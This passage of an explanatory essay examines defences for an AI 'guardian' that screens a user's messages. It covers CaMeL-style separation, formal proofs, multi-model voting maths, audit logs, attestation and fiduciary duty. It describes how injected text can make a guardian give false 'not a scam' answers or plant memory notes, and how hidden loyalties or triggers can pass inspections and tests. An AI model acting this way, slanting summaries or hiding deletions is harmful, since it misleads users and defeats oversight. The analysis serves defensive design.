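
Ordinary code can check an action against an exact rule, such as whether Ruth has approved a payment, but it has no such rule for whether a summary is fair. A CaMeL agent that shows Ruth a distorted summary is working as programmed, because its program displays whatever the quarantined model wrote. Dongol notes that an injection in a two-model system can do no more than corrupt an answer, but Ruth needs a guardian mostly for accurate answers.

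Hostile text can also affect which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program warns Ruth only when the quarantined model detects a scam, the thief just has to make that model answer "not a scam". Ruth then gets no warning and sends the money herself, without the agent doing anything unauthorised.

Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL does not inspect what the agent tells its user. Like Figueroa, they suggest checking each answer for suspicious content before showing it, but such a check would probably miss a summary that merely described the trading platform as regulated.

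A designer can also limit the quarantined model's output. The model might answer only a few fixed questions, such as whether the message asks for money and which company it names. Ordinary code would then look up the company in the regulator's register, check the age of the website, and build a note from prewritten sentences. Five yes-or-no questions allow only 32 sets of answers, so the thief could not put his own telephone number or a reassuring sentence in the note. He might still cause the model to give a wrong answer. This design works for scams because a few facts are usually enough to identify one, but Ruth could not learn much about Daniel's argument on farming from five yes-or-no answers.

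The same code could protect the guardian's memory by preventing web page content from being stored as something Ruth said. This would not stop the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found, because their text arrives as the user's own request, which CaMeL treats as harmless.

### Proofs about the code around the model

These designs rely on ordinary code to enforce the rules, and attackers have often exploited mistakes in such code. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, but it used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that a project with the company Theorem used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

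The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. A fuzz test can show only that the inputs it tried were harmless. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, in a few weeks, Claude turned these tests into statements about every input under 64 megabytes and wrote proofs of them, which a separate program checked. The proofs show that the programs cannot crash or make memory errors on those inputs. They assume a simplified version of Linux running one task at a time on a RISC-V chip, and they do not rule out other kinds of bugs.

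The flaws Ormandy found in Symantec's products were memory errors of this kind. The maker of Ruth's guardian could use similar proofs to show that a malicious PDF cannot take over the code that opens it. The maker would have to prove this for its own version of the code, since most phones and laptops do not use RISC-V chips.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did similar work for the Arm instruction set, which most phones use. Their AI agents at Google DeepMind proved that the code behind the messaging app Signal provides the main security guarantees of its encryption. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody has to read them because a small program checks every step. People do have to examine the about 26,000 lines that describe the chip and the security guarantees, because a mistake there could make the proofs describe the wrong thing. That is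 not much more than the 20,000-line core used as an example of a small trusted base in the kernel developer's blog.

A guardian's maker could use such proofs to verify the encrypted link between Ruth's phone and the server, or to show that the updater rejects files with invalid signatures, which eScan's updater did not do. The interpreter that enforces separation would also be a good place to use them. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes treats a value as trustworthy when it depends indirectly on hostile data.

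A guardian's judgment can't yet be proved correct, because it still has no specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the specification someone wrote, and that writing the specification is now the hard part. Even if an engineer proved that the software performs every calculation in the model correctly, the model could still wrongly conclude that the trading platform is safe.

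### Several guardians voting

Instead of making one guardian more reliable, Ruth could use three and follow the majority. Suppose each one misjudges 10 per cent of messages. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same message is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose 30 per cent of each guardian's errors have a cause they all share, such as a new kind of scam that was missing from their training data. All three are then wrong together about 3 per cent of messages. On the other 97 per cent, each one errs independently about 7.2 per cent of the time, which makes the majority wrong about 1.49 per cent of the time. The total is

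0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0149 = 0.044

or 4.4 per cent. Adding guardians reduces only the independent errors, so no number of them can bring the total below 3 per cent.

| Number of guardians | Majority wrong, no shared errors | 30% of errors shared | 79% of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.0% | 7.9% |

The last column is based on *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall exactly together. In the simple model above, this means that about 79 per cent of errors are shared. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3, and the 30 per cent column corresponds to about 0.28.

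Real guardians may do better than the figures in the last column. GPT-4o is now an old model, and forecasting differs from spotting scams. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned separately.

Still, models also share errors outside forecasting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer or built on the same base. Ruth would therefore lose some of the benefit of voting if she chose the three most accurate guardians, or three brands that use the same underlying model. An attacker can also search for a message that fools all of them, as Chen and colleagues sometimes managed with seven models.

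The voting rule affects which mistakes Ruth sees. Suppose each of her three guardians misses 10 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless messages, and their errors are independent. If she heeds a warning from any of them, only 0.1 per cent of scams get past all three, but 27 per cent of harmless messages trigger a warning.

Voting does not protect Ruth's privacy. Two honest guardians can outvote a dishonest one, but all three read her messages, and any of them could leak what it reads. She would probably gain more from adding a different kind of check, such as telephoning Daniel on the number she has always used, because the call is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a language model.

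### Originals, logs and portable data

Ruth can check an advisory guardian against the original messages, but most people rarely look. A designer could make checking easier by linking each sentence of a summary to the passage it came from, or by showing her a few randomly chosen items in full each week. Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. Ruth might, for example, read one newspaper without the guardian's help, which would also give her something to compare its summaries with.

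A guardian that blocks messages may keep an incomplete log, but Ruth's email provider could keep a separate list of everything it delivered, with a fingerprint of each message's exact contents. A simple program could then check that every message either reached Ruth unchanged or appears in the guardian's log. This would expose secret deletion and rewriting, unless the same company ran both the email service and the guardian. Ruth would still have to judge whether the guardian was right to block the messages it did.

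Some technologists want to keep people's data separate from the AI systems that use it. Ruth's messages, preferences and corrections would be kept in a store that she controls, so she could see what her guardian had read, correct mistakes and withdraw access. Tim Berners-Lee's Solid project, which predates today's assistants, already lets people store their data separately from the applications that use it.

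A separate store would make it easier to leave a bad guardian, because the new one could start with everything the old one had been told. Ruth could run a second guardian on last month's messages and compare the two before choosing. In the European Union, data protection law gives people the right to a machine-readable copy of much of the personal data they have given a company. That right generally does not cover what the company has inferred about them, which may be the part of a guardian that took longest to build.

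Portable data can carry old problems to a new guardian. If someone has planted a note that the trading platform is reliable, the new guardian will read it too. The store would need to record who wrote each entry and when, so that Ruth or a program could find and remove anything that did not come from her. The store would also attract thieves, as a full digital copy of her would.

### Proving which software is running

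Running the guardian on Ruth's own phone keeps her messages away from its maker, but a phone cannot run the largest models. Gwern prefers a sealed server that she can check from a distance through attestation. The check has three steps:

1. When the server starts, a security chip calculates a fingerprint of the software.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
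3. Ruth's phone verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version that independent inspectors have examined. If they differ, the phone sends nothing.

Checking the fingerprint of the running program prevents the maker from passing an inspection with one program and then running another. If the phone accepts only fingerprints on a public list, the maker also cannot secretly give one user a special version, which was one of the US government's fears about Kaspersky. The fingerprint has to cover the model's weights and standing instructions as well as the program. Otherwise a company could change a guardian's behaviour by editing a few sentences of its instructions, as xAI did with Grok.

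Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it can be trusted. If inspectors fail to find a secret loyalty in the model, the phone will approve that model every time. Continual training would also change the weights of Gwern's guardian, so they would soon stop matching any version that inspectors had seen. The server could instead attest to the original model and the training program, and inspectors could check how that program handles new data.

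The chip and its manufacturer also become part of Ruth's trusted computing base. Sealed hardware has failed before. Tallam and Miller cite an attack that used patterns of memory use to extract information from Intel's SGX, a protected area inside a processor.

### A duty of loyalty

A maker could adopt all these designs and still train its guardian to be lenient with advertisers. The law might discourage this by treating the maker as a fiduciary, someone who must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that a company offering a long-term AI assistant owes its users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, because it controls how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and how it keeps users engaged.

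If the trading platform paid the maker of Ruth's guardian for favourable treatment, the maker would breach its duty of loyalty by accepting the money and its duty of candour by hiding it. Lange holds that these duties apply whether or not the user suffers harm. That would help Ruth, who could seldom prove that a slanted summary had changed her vote or cost her money.

The duty would have to fall on the company, because an AI system cannot be sued or pay damages. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems have no legal personality and so cannot take on fiduciary obligations (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026).

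*Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 29 June that the US senator was preparing legislation. He wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, according to *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (CBS News). Gollmann showed that the word "trusted" can mean very little, so the registry's value would depend on the evidence a company had to supply before its agent counted as trusted.

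*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. Experts told reporters that existing law might not cover agents that go rogue, and Congress was still drafting bills. As of early December 2026, no federal statute appears to impose a general duty of loyalty on the makers of AI agents.

A narrower protection already exists in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted. It lets people cancel certain mistaken transactions with a company's automated agent. If an investor types an extra zero and the agent gives her no chance to correct it, she can undo the purchase, provided she acts promptly and has not benefited from it. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* treats this rule as a minimum that terms of service cannot remove. The rule covers mistakes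 made while buying something, so it would not help someone whose guardian had misled her about a candidate.

Loyal Agents has also turned fiduciary duties into tests of how agents behave, with 40 consumer scenarios and seven business ones. Regulators could use such tests to catch open favouritism, but a model with a hidden trigger might pass them all.

A duty of loyalty would give Ruth a stronger claim once somebody had discovered a betrayal. It would not by itself have exposed Avast's sales of browsing data. It also would not stop a maker's own government from giving it orders, and the main American objection to Kaspersky was that its government could do so.
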